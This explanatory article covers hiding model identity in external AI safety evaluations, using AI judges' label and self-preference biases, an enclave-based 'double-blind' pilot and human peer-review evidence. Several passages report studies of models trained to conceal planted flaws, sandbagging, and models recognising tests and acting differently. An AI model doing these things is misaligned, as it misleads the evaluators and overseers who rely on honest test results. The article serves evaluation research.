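# Hiding Model Identity in External AI Evaluations and Its Effect on Findings

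## What does it mean to hide a model's identity in an evaluation?

An external evaluation is a test of an AI system by people outside the company that built it, such as a government institute, a university group or a non-profit auditor. Companies test their own systems too, but they have a stake in the results.

Two common forms of evaluation are benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare systems. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system break its rules or cause harm to find its flaws, and they adapt their attempts as they go. The usual summary figure for red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what it should refuse. An AI judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs, now often decides which attempts succeeded. CSET, a research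 centre at Georgetown University, looked at 18 tools that run such tests directly and found that more than half use AI judges and none has built-in support for human scoring.

Blinding means keeping a participant in an evaluation from knowing which model or developer is being tested. Medical researchers similarly keep patients in a trial from knowing whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. In an AI evaluation, the organiser replaces the model's real name with a neutral code name, such as "Model A". Unblinding means revealing the real names at a set point, either to everyone or to chosen people.

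### Whom an organiser can blind, and when

Suppose two invented companies each sell a chatbot: Marlow sells Kestrel 4, and Denby sells Otter 2. A safety institute wants to find out which chatbot more readily helps a user make a poison. Its work has five stages: setting up access, testing, scoring, analysis and publication.

Someone at the institute has to know which models are being tested, because they must sign the agreements with Marlow and Denby, collect the account keys and pay the bills. This access manager can still blind everyone who comes after by routing both chatbots through the institute's own interface as Model A and Model B. Deciding how much else to tell the evaluators is harder. According to CSET, red teamers begin from a threat model, which describes the system, its weak points and the situations in which those would matter. Telling them that the system is "a general chatbot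 that can search the web" gives them a starting point. Each further detail helps them plan, but also narrows down which product it could be.

Blinding during testing means hiding each model's identity from the tester, who sends 200 attack prompts to each model. A tester who knows that Model B is Otter 2 can start with tricks that worked on Otter 1, while a blinded tester has to work out from the replies what sort of system Model B is.

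A judge, human or AI, reads the replies and marks each attack as a success or a failure. The institute can blind the judge even if the testers knew which models they were attacking, because it only has to remove the model names from the transcripts. This is meant to prevent a label effect, which is a change in the score caused by the name shown when the output is the same.

Then an analyst turns the marks into findings. Suppose 18 attacks succeeded against Model A and 30 against Model B, for attack success rates of 9% and 15%. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes significant if the analyst excludes three disputed successes against Model A. An analyst who remembers that Denby's last chatbot did badly may be more willing to exclude them. Blinding removes that temptation, but an analyst who does not know what Model B is may struggle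 to explain why it did worse.

Hiding a model's identity at publication means hiding it from the reader. The institute can print "Model B failed in 15% of attempts" without naming the model. It can also tell Denby privately which result is Denby's, or tell only a regulator.

An organiser can hide a model's identity from the tester, the judge, the analyst, the reader, or any combination of these four roles. That makes fifteen different ways to run a blinded evaluation, so the phrase "blind evaluation" alone doesn't specify who was blinded. In a small team, one person may hold several roles. An access manager who also scores transcripts, for example, is hard to blind because they already know which account was used for which model.

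### The layers of identity

The name "Otter 2" covers several facts: the developer (Denby), the model family (Otter), the version and the served system. The version may be more specific than the "2" in the name if Denby updates the model every few weeks. The served system is the model together with the prompts, filters, tools and settings through which users reach it. For example, Denby might offer Otter 2 in its own app, behind a filter that blocks questions about toxins, and also through a bare programming interface. These are the same version but different served systems, and their attack success rates could differ widely.

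An evaluation can name the company behind a model while hiding which version was tested. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain why a developer might prefer this. The qualities that make a model useful to customers can make it do worse in an audit, so the developer has an incentive to send evaluators a more cautious version than the one it sells. A reader who sees "Denby" on the report would then know which company made the model but wrongly assume that the product on sale was the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique, arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about the model. In a blinded test, such an ID would also let testers confirm that they had attacked the same version all week without learning whose it was, provided that nobody showed them the list matching IDs to products.

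A model's writing can also carry traces of its family when its name is hidden. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations from real use, written by each of the six, and asked whether each conversation looked like a test. On a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test), conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53 and those by Gemini models 0.60. All six judges rated the Claude Opus conversations as the most like real use. The identity of the writing model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and the researchers traced most of that to style. The judges weren't asked to name the family, so the study doesn't show that they could identify it, but a code name would not have removed these traces.

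A displayed name can also be false. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", a fictional product and company, for an auditing experiment in *AuditBench*. Anyone who relied on the name would have been wrong about both the developer and the model family.

### Other things that go by the name "blind"

Much of the literature uses the same vocabulary for practices that leave the model's identity in the open.

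The PRISM-4 experiment hid each model's flaw from the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. Its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58% with the best additional tool. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how well the auditing methods work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a "blinded" team that had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities, and an "unblinded" analysis afterwards.

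Other researchers try to keep the model itself from noticing the test. Li and colleagues define evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell evaluation from real use. They measured it in 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a task to conceal what it can do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue its verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Code names don't prevent this. If Kestrel 4 can tell that the question about poisons comes from a safety institute, hiding its name from the institute's staff won't change that.

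Another practice is hiding the test questions from the developer, which Google DeepMind did in the summer of 2026 under the name "double-blind".

### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on 27 August 2026, Google announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In a medical trial, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the people treating them know who received which treatment. Here it means that the evaluators cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The model's identity was not hidden, since the evaluators knew that they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the announcement mentions a Gemini Flash Lite model.

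In one of the two tests, AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed those questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of questions, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

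The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. One side sends its secret model weights, and the other its secret questions, into a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The code runs only after both sides have approved it, and the enclave then releases the results and closes down. In the AVERI test, the institute's own staff decrypted and scored the answers.

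The word "cryptographic" may overstate how much this protected the evaluators, because the guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, which requires more trust in the company, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Google's code ran without full inspection because rewriting it in open-source parts would have been too large a job, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot still went further than a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and a handful of biology questions). But the technical report gives no scores from either test, so the pilot offers no evidence on whether this kind of secrecy changes a result.

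### The mutual privacy problem

The pilot was an answer to a standoff. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes it, one side always had to take the risk: either the company handed over its model, or the evaluator handed over the test. (OpenMined is the non-profit whose software ran the pilot.)

Bucknall and colleagues had formally defined the standoff the year before. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The parties have a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and the problem is mutual if P_E and R_M overlap too.

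In practice, model owners and evaluators each have secrets that the other may want or end up seeing. Owners guard their weights, their training methods and data, and the details of their safeguards. Evaluators may want any of these, and often want a version of the model with the safeguards removed, to see what it can do at worst. Evaluators guard their questions and scoring methods, because a company that knows them can train its model for the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected the official emissions test and adjusted the pollution controls accordingly. Even an owner that doesn't want to read the questions wants assurance that the evaluators are staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to monitor them. When the test runs through the owner's own servers, as most do, the owner can see everything. The makers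 of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set back.

Letting a developer see how evaluators test its model may improve the evaluation. After an outside group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the group find more if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit, and keep their independence, through deeper access and more information.

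Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to know more about a model, including how its developer trained it, because this helps them explain their findings and suggest fixes. Blinding instead withholds information from testers. It also differs in purpose from an enclave, which protects a company's secrets. In a blinded evaluation, the organiser uses a code name to hide an identity that the company normally advertises, for fear that knowing it will affect people's judgement.

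### What hiding names might gain and lose

Hiding a model's identity is meant to make scores fairer. A judge who expects good work from Marlow and trouble from Denby might pass an evasive reply from Kestrel but fail the same reply from Otter. If the judge sees only Model A and Model B, there is no developer's name to prompt those expectations. Hiding identity is also meant to reduce gaming. Marlow might enter several versions of Kestrel and publicise only the best result, or tune one for a well-known ranking. A result is less useful as advertising if the institute withholds the model's name until the result is final, or never releases it.

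Hiding the name also raises concerns. Testers who don't know that Model B is an Otter may spend their week rediscovering what is already public about Otters, and miss the attack that a criminal, who knows which chatbot they are using, would try on the first day. And if the published finding is only that Model B explained how to make a poison, customers don't know which model to avoid, regulators don't know which company to contact, and Denby can't respond or make changes.

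An institute can hide a model's name at one stage of an evaluation and reveal it at the next. Where it should hide the name depends on how much knowing it raises or lowers scores, and on how many flaws testers miss when they don't know it.

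## How much do developers' names change the scores AI judges give?

An AI judge's prompt usually contains instructions, marking criteria, the original question and the output to be marked. The judge replies with a score, such as 7 out of 10, or with a choice between two outputs. If the prompt also includes a line such as "Response from Otter 2", that line can change the score, as any other text in the prompt can.

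### How to measure a label effect

To measure a label effect, a researcher keeps the output fixed and changes only the name. Suppose a judge gives the same reply from Otter 2 a score of 6.0 with no name, 5.5 with its true name and 6.4 with the false name "Kestrel 4". The true name lowered the score by 0.5 and the false name raised it by 0.4. True names always appear with their own model's writing, so researchers swap names to test whether a name has the same effect on another model's writing.

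Judges also give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researcher has to repeat each version many times. For judges that choose between two outputs, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff subtract this noise directly in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). If 12% of verdicts change when the researcher adds the names, and 4% change when the researcher resends the original prompt, the excess is 8 percentage points.

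A label effect is different from self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Self-preference can occur even when names are hidden. It is also harder to measure, because a judge may score its own outputs highly because they are good.

### Real model names

The largest reported label effects come from *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: no names, true names, and two arrangements of swapped names. It voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

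Claude's votes for its own posts show how much the name could matter:

| Name shown on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes they received |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude (true) | 60% |
| ChatGPT (false) | 54.2% |
| Gemini (false) | 18.5% |

Across all the judges, the name "Claude" tended to raise a post's results and "Gemini" to lower them. Gemini gave its own posts 11% of its votes under their true name and 51% under Claude's. Saraf and colleagues found swings of up to 50 percentage points in votes and 12 in ratings.

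Votes probably move further than ratings because a vote records only which post won. If two posts are nearly equal, a slight preference for one name can decide the vote. For example, in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), experimenters drew two summaries from the same language model, then labelled one "LLM" and the other "TradML" (traditional machine learning). With the simplest prompt, this moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict the labels favoured.

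The blog experiment used only ten titles, a small sample, and the paper reports no significance tests. The swaps also changed every name at once. When Claude's posts were labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's posts were labelled "Claude", so the fall to 18.5% combines a penalty for one name with a boost for a competitor. The names were also real and had reputations. Claude's posts did better as "ChatGPT" than with no name, which suggests that the judge's associations with "Gemini" lowered their score, not merely the fact that the name belonged to another model.

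Newer judges seem to react less to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score four documents that Popov had written and never put online. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". Each judge scored each document under each filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all. Compared with a neutral or human name, an AI model's name in the filename lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's average score by 0.09 points out of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, and raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12.

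The names had larger effects on some documents than those averages show. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. All the scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8, so half a point was a substantial part of the range. A large test can therefore show a small average effect even when the names have distorted many individual scores.

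For 439 questions, Lukassen and colleagues put a famous model's name on the worse of two answers and a weak model's name on the better one. They called a judge biased if the names clearly changed at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. None of the five language models from 2026 met that threshold, but three of eight "typed decision models" did. Typed decision models return a probability for each option without writing any text. They are cheaper, so an organiser with many transcripts to mark might well choose one.

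This test does not show that the best models are free of label effects. Its prompts told the judges to ignore the names, which the blog experiment apparently did not do, and names have less influence when there is a clear gap in quality. In the typed decision models, most of the irrelevant cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, including names, mainly changed close calls. Verdicts flipped 30% of the time when the judge had originally given them a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when it had been above 0.9. In red teaming, the close calls are replies that partly refuse or that give harmful but vague information. If 10 of Otter's 200 replies are like this and its name tips the verdict on half of them, its attack success rate moves by 2.5 percentage points.

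### "Your own" and "another language model"

When a judge sees a real developer's name, it may react to the brand's reputation or to being told that the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues separated these two possible causes in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) by removing the brands. They also removed the prose so that no judge could respond to a familiar writing style.

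Ten models chose from 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model picked the 20 sentences most useful for writing one story, and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The models wrote nothing themselves, but their choices were still distinctive. A simple classifier that used only which sentences a model had picked identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

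The same ten models then judged all 300 selections three times each, without labels, for a total of 9,000 runs. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the parts depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, scoring its own 1.09 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

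Much of this was a difference in quality, since Kimi's selections also got high scores from nearly every other judge. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. An average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. But two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything the same few scores, so their scores barely distinguished one selection from another. Without those two judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, which is effectively zero.

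Dropping judges after seeing their scores can look like selecting them to get a particular result, so Chae and colleagues put all ten back and let the size of the self-preference vary by judge. The average was again 0.18, but the uncertainty now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. This analysis found no shared tendency for judges to favour themselves, but they differed a great deal, so some individual judges may still do so.

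For the labelled runs, the researchers made 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's, which the judge had scored almost equally when their sources were hidden. The judge then saw each selection separately, introduced as either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 runs.

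Judges scored the same selection higher on every criterion when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model". The gap ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges leaned toward "your own", but in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored selections labelled "your own" 0.30 points above its blind scores and those labelled "another language model" 0.34 points below. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another language model".

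Chae and colleagues tentatively suggest why the preference appeared in one experiment but not the other. A blind judge had only a list of sentences that somebody else had written, and the pattern in the choices may have been too faint for the judge to recognize its own list. The label provided that information directly. If this explanation is right, hiding the label worked so well because nothing else in the material showed who had chosen the sentences.

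They also repeated the labelled test on 90 research proposals, after using another model to even out the writing style. Labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The effect carries over to prose, but it is smaller and can change direction depending on what the judge is asked to rate.

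### When the judge's own identity changes

The words "your own" connect an output to the judge. An experimenter can also make this connection by telling the judge which model it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this almost by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models to match model names with good words such as "love" and bad words such as "war". In its public app, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the good words and its rivals with the bad ones at least 90% of the time. Through the programming interface, it did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

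The app's hidden instructions apparently told the model it was ChatGPT, while the programming interface did not. When Lehr and colleagues added one line telling GPT-4o it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91% to 94%. When they told it it was Gemini or Claude, it matched the good words with that name more than 99% of the time. The effect appeared even with "Kingo", an invented model that could have no reputation.

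The assigned identity also changed ratings of products, though by much less. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a medical chatbot an average safety rating of 4.8 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.6 if it ran on Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 4.6 and the Gemini version 5.1. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which involved job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

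An organiser who wants to blind an AI judge should therefore check the judge's instructions as well as the transcripts. A judge whose instructions include "You are Otter 2" can link itself to Otter's name wherever a test shows it. But its identity alone doesn't predict whether it will score its own family higher or lower. In Popov's test, two of the three judges scored documents slightly lower, on average, under their own family's name than under a rival's.

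### What a judge expects of a source

A University of Zurich study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), shows how a label can create expectations about what a source should say. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 assessments in total. The statements were presented either with no source or as the work of one of several kinds of human author, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

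When the judges saw no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Agreement fell substantially with some sources but not with others, though UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the university's own summary, describes it as substantially reduced once the judges saw a source. Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one percentage point for each of the four judges. The large drops came with "a person from China". For DeepSeek's model, that label lowered agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics.

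In one case, DeepSeek's model scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to hold the opposite view, so it marked the statement down for not matching its stated source.

That mechanism could matter for developers' names, since companies have reputations for caution or recklessness. A judge that associates Marlow with strict refusals might read a vague reply from Kestrel as a refusal, or might mark it harshly for falling short of Marlow's standard. The Zurich study did not test this, and its judges rated opinions, not safety. But names mattered most in that study where the judge had a definite expectation about the text, so a small average label effect doesn't rule out a large one on a particular topic.

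### What remains when the names are gone

Hiding developers' names does not remove a judge's preference for a certain writing style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order.

To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

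self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This self-preference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32.

Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the true names visible. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced this bias. The bias probably comes from style, layout and shared ideas about what makes an answer good, which all remain when the organiser deletes a name.

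This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, whose blind judges showed no general self-preference. The results probably differ because a medical answer is full of the model's own writing, unlike a list of somebody else's sentences. Red-teaming transcripts are much closer to the medical answers. Small changes of wording also seem to matter. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words with synonyms made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

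Some apparent self-preference has causes other than favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are objectively better. The harmful kind, preferring one's own wrong answer, persists mainly on tasks the judge does badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote more or less at random on a question it cannot answer. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. That rate accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

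However, random voting does not explain well how the strongest models in the medical study ranked their own answers. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The panel as a whole placed Claude Opus 5's answers at 1.89, and Opus placed them even closer to first, whereas random ranking would have moved them towards 4.5. The study cannot yet show which ranking was right, because the doctors' blind review of the answers is not complete. Opus's ranking might reflect merits in its answers that the other judges' rankings did not.

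In Popov's second experiment, three models wrote 90 texts and then judged them. Each judge's scores depended more on whether its own family had written a text than on whether the text carried its family's name. When no author was named, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points out of 10 higher than expected, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family's 0.34 higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's 0.28 lower. Putting the judge's own family's name on those texts, instead of a rival's, added only 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for each of the others.

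A safety institute should therefore not let a judge from Denby's model family score Otter's transcripts alone and call the result fair because the transcripts say "Model B". Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families. A judge unrelated to any of the tested models would avoid the most direct form of the problem, though it would still have its own preferences. None of these experiments scored red-teaming transcripts, so we don't know how leniently a judge would score a harmful reply written in its own style.

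### A code name is a label too

Replacing "Otter 2" with "Model B" removes Otter's reputation, but the judge still sees a label. In a small 2026 experiment on code review, three freely downloadable models decided whether to accept a piece of code or test it first, and only the tag naming the code's author changed. Every family of model names made one reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, less likely to accept the code. The largest drop in its probability of accepting, 0.20, came from "an external assistant", a label with no reputation.

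An invented model name in the tag also made another reviewer, Qwen3.6-27B, more likely to accept code, by about 0.08. When the instructions were in Polish instead of English, invented names made it slightly less likely to accept code. The experiment used only 63 pairs of correct and faulty code samples, and the reviewers ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the results show that even a name nobody has heard of can affect a reviewer's decisions.

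A fair comparison needs labels that affect every model's score equally, even if that effect isn't zero. "Model A" and "Model B" come closer to this than "our baseline" and "an external assistant", or than a code name for one model and a real name for the other. The organiser can also shuffle the letters, so that Otter is Model A in half of the transcripts and Model B in the rest. Both companies then benefit equally from any advantage of the letter "A". Shuffling the order of the outputs does the same for position, which still affects some judges' verdicts. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping two answers changed up to 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for typed decision models, and at most 6 for language models from 2026.

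## How much do names change what human evaluators report?

A direct test would be to show people the same chatbot reply, tell half of them that ChatGPT wrote it and the other half that DeepSeek did, and compare their ratings. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Many researchers have varied a simpler label, "human" or "AI". Researchers in two older fields, peer review and clinical trials, have also compared assessors who know what they are judging with assessors who don't.

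### Tests that involve model names

Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, collects votes both with and without the models' names shown. Only votes between anonymous models count towards its public leaderboard. The site keeps votes from its "side by side" mode, where users choose the models by name, for research. Comparing the two sets of votes wouldn't isolate the effect of names, because people who choose their own models may also ask different questions.

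Two blind comparisons from 2025 tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against its predecessor, GPT-4o, which some users missed. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site, built by an anonymous X user, that showed visitors pairs of replies and then told them which model they had favoured. The site drew over 213,000 views, but that figure doesn't count votes, and the early results came from users who chose to post theirs. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, ran a more careful comparison in which people chatted with both models as "Model A" and "Model B", with the letters shuffled for each conversation. Heiner's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* reports a slight preference for GPT-4o across 490 evaluators and 850 interactions. Neither comparison included a group that saw the names, so we can't tell from them how names would have changed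 the results.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came closest to varying the developer. They introduced GPT-4o to 403 American adults as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. GPT-4o spent three rounds arguing against each participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, participants who saw the Chinese name trusted the model's intentions less, but they trusted its competence no less. The name made no detectable difference to how much participants changed their minds, or to how often they conceded a point or argued back.

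A name can therefore lower people's expectations without changing how they respond to a chatbot's replies. But these participants were debating the chatbot rather than evaluating it, and the invented companies had no reputation beyond their nationality. A safety evaluator who has read about Otter's past failures has much more specific information than that.

### "Human" and "AI" labels

The experiments on human and AI labels are larger and more similar to scoring. For *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled field experiment with answers to popular questions. They told half of the participants whether a human or an AI had written each answer. Participants preferred the AI's answers overall, but the preference was significantly smaller among those who knew the source.

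Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much authorship labels change readers' choices. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. With no labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. True labels lowered that to 47.8%, and reversed labels raised it to 61.5%.

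The reported bias of 13.7 percentage points is the difference between the true and reversed labels. An organiser deciding whether to hide names would care more about the difference between true labels and no labels, which was 7.5 points. The labels also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so some of the effect may come from his reputation. The researchers repeated the experiment with plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" labels and found a similar bias, but only in AI judges.

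In Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, the labels mattered only when the work was bad. The researchers showed 505 people 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each person saw one of four labels throughout, or none, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings for the fallacious comments:

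| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People rated the sound comments about the same under every label. Ratings under the "AI" label also differed little from ratings with no label, so the bias was leniency towards humans rather than harshness towards AI. If developers' names work the same way, a trusted company's name would distort safety tests the most, because judges in those tests have to notice bad replies.

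The two experiments found different results for AI judges. Haverals and Martin found a bias of 34.3 points in 13 models, well above the human figure. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave much the same ratings under every label. The task and the way the judge answers probably matter a great deal, as with the large swings that Saraf and colleagues found in AI judges' votes.

Labels can also have very little effect on people. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate relationship advice on five-point scales. Advice written by GPT-4 averaged 4.13 for quality when readers thought a human had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had. Across all the advice, the effect of the label didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The actual author mattered more, with GPT-4's texts averaging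 4.02 and the human ones 3.58. The label had little effect even though the researchers had dropped 288 people who couldn't correctly recall their instructions, which included the label.

None of these figures estimates how much "Marlow" or "Denby" would move a score. Every model in a safety evaluation is an AI, so the contrast between "human" and "AI" that drove these experiments is missing. On the other hand, a company's reputation for safety, unlike a "human" or "AI" label, bears directly on what a safety evaluator is rating.

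### What peer review adds

Peer review, in which experts judge whether other researchers' papers deserve publication, is a closer comparison in one respect, because the authors are all of the same kind and differ mainly in reputation, and the criteria leave plenty of room for opinion.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment conducted during the real selection of papers for a computer science conference. Four committee members reviewed each paper, but only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Because both pairs of reviewers judged the same papers, better work from famous authors cannot explain the difference. However,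 *The role of author identities in peer review* points to published concerns about the experiment's design and statistics.

Huber and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of authors' names using one economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. According to *Pandora's Box*, they first recruited reviewers without showing them any author's name, then randomly gave each one a version that listed only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The version listing Smith got the highest marks. Because the reviewers signed up before seeing a name, the result can't be due to Smith's admirers volunteering.

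Other studies find smaller effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little bias in reviews of abstracts. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, in which reviewers who saw the names favoured senior coauthors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same with and without names, but this was partly because reviewers, like AI judges, are inconsistent anyway.

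Hiding names may even increase disagreement. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) reports that reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied significantly more when they couldn't see the authors, and that blinding reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped. The researchers count the extra variation as a loss of reliability. But two reviewers who both trust a famous name will agree more often whether or not the paper is good. So if an institute's human judges agree less when Otter is labeled "Model B", their scores haven't necessarily become worse.

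### What clinical trials add

Medicine has the most evidence, and its two main bodies of evidence conflict. In some trials, one set of assessors knows which patients received the new treatment and another set does not, and both judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials of this kind, with 4,391 patients, and calculated for each:

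ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

The odds ratio compares the odds of failure in treated patients with the odds in the control group, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. If the blinded assessors' verdicts give an odds ratio of 0.50 and the unblinded assessors' give 0.32, dividing the second by the first gives 0.64. The average across the trials was also 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratios by 36% on average.

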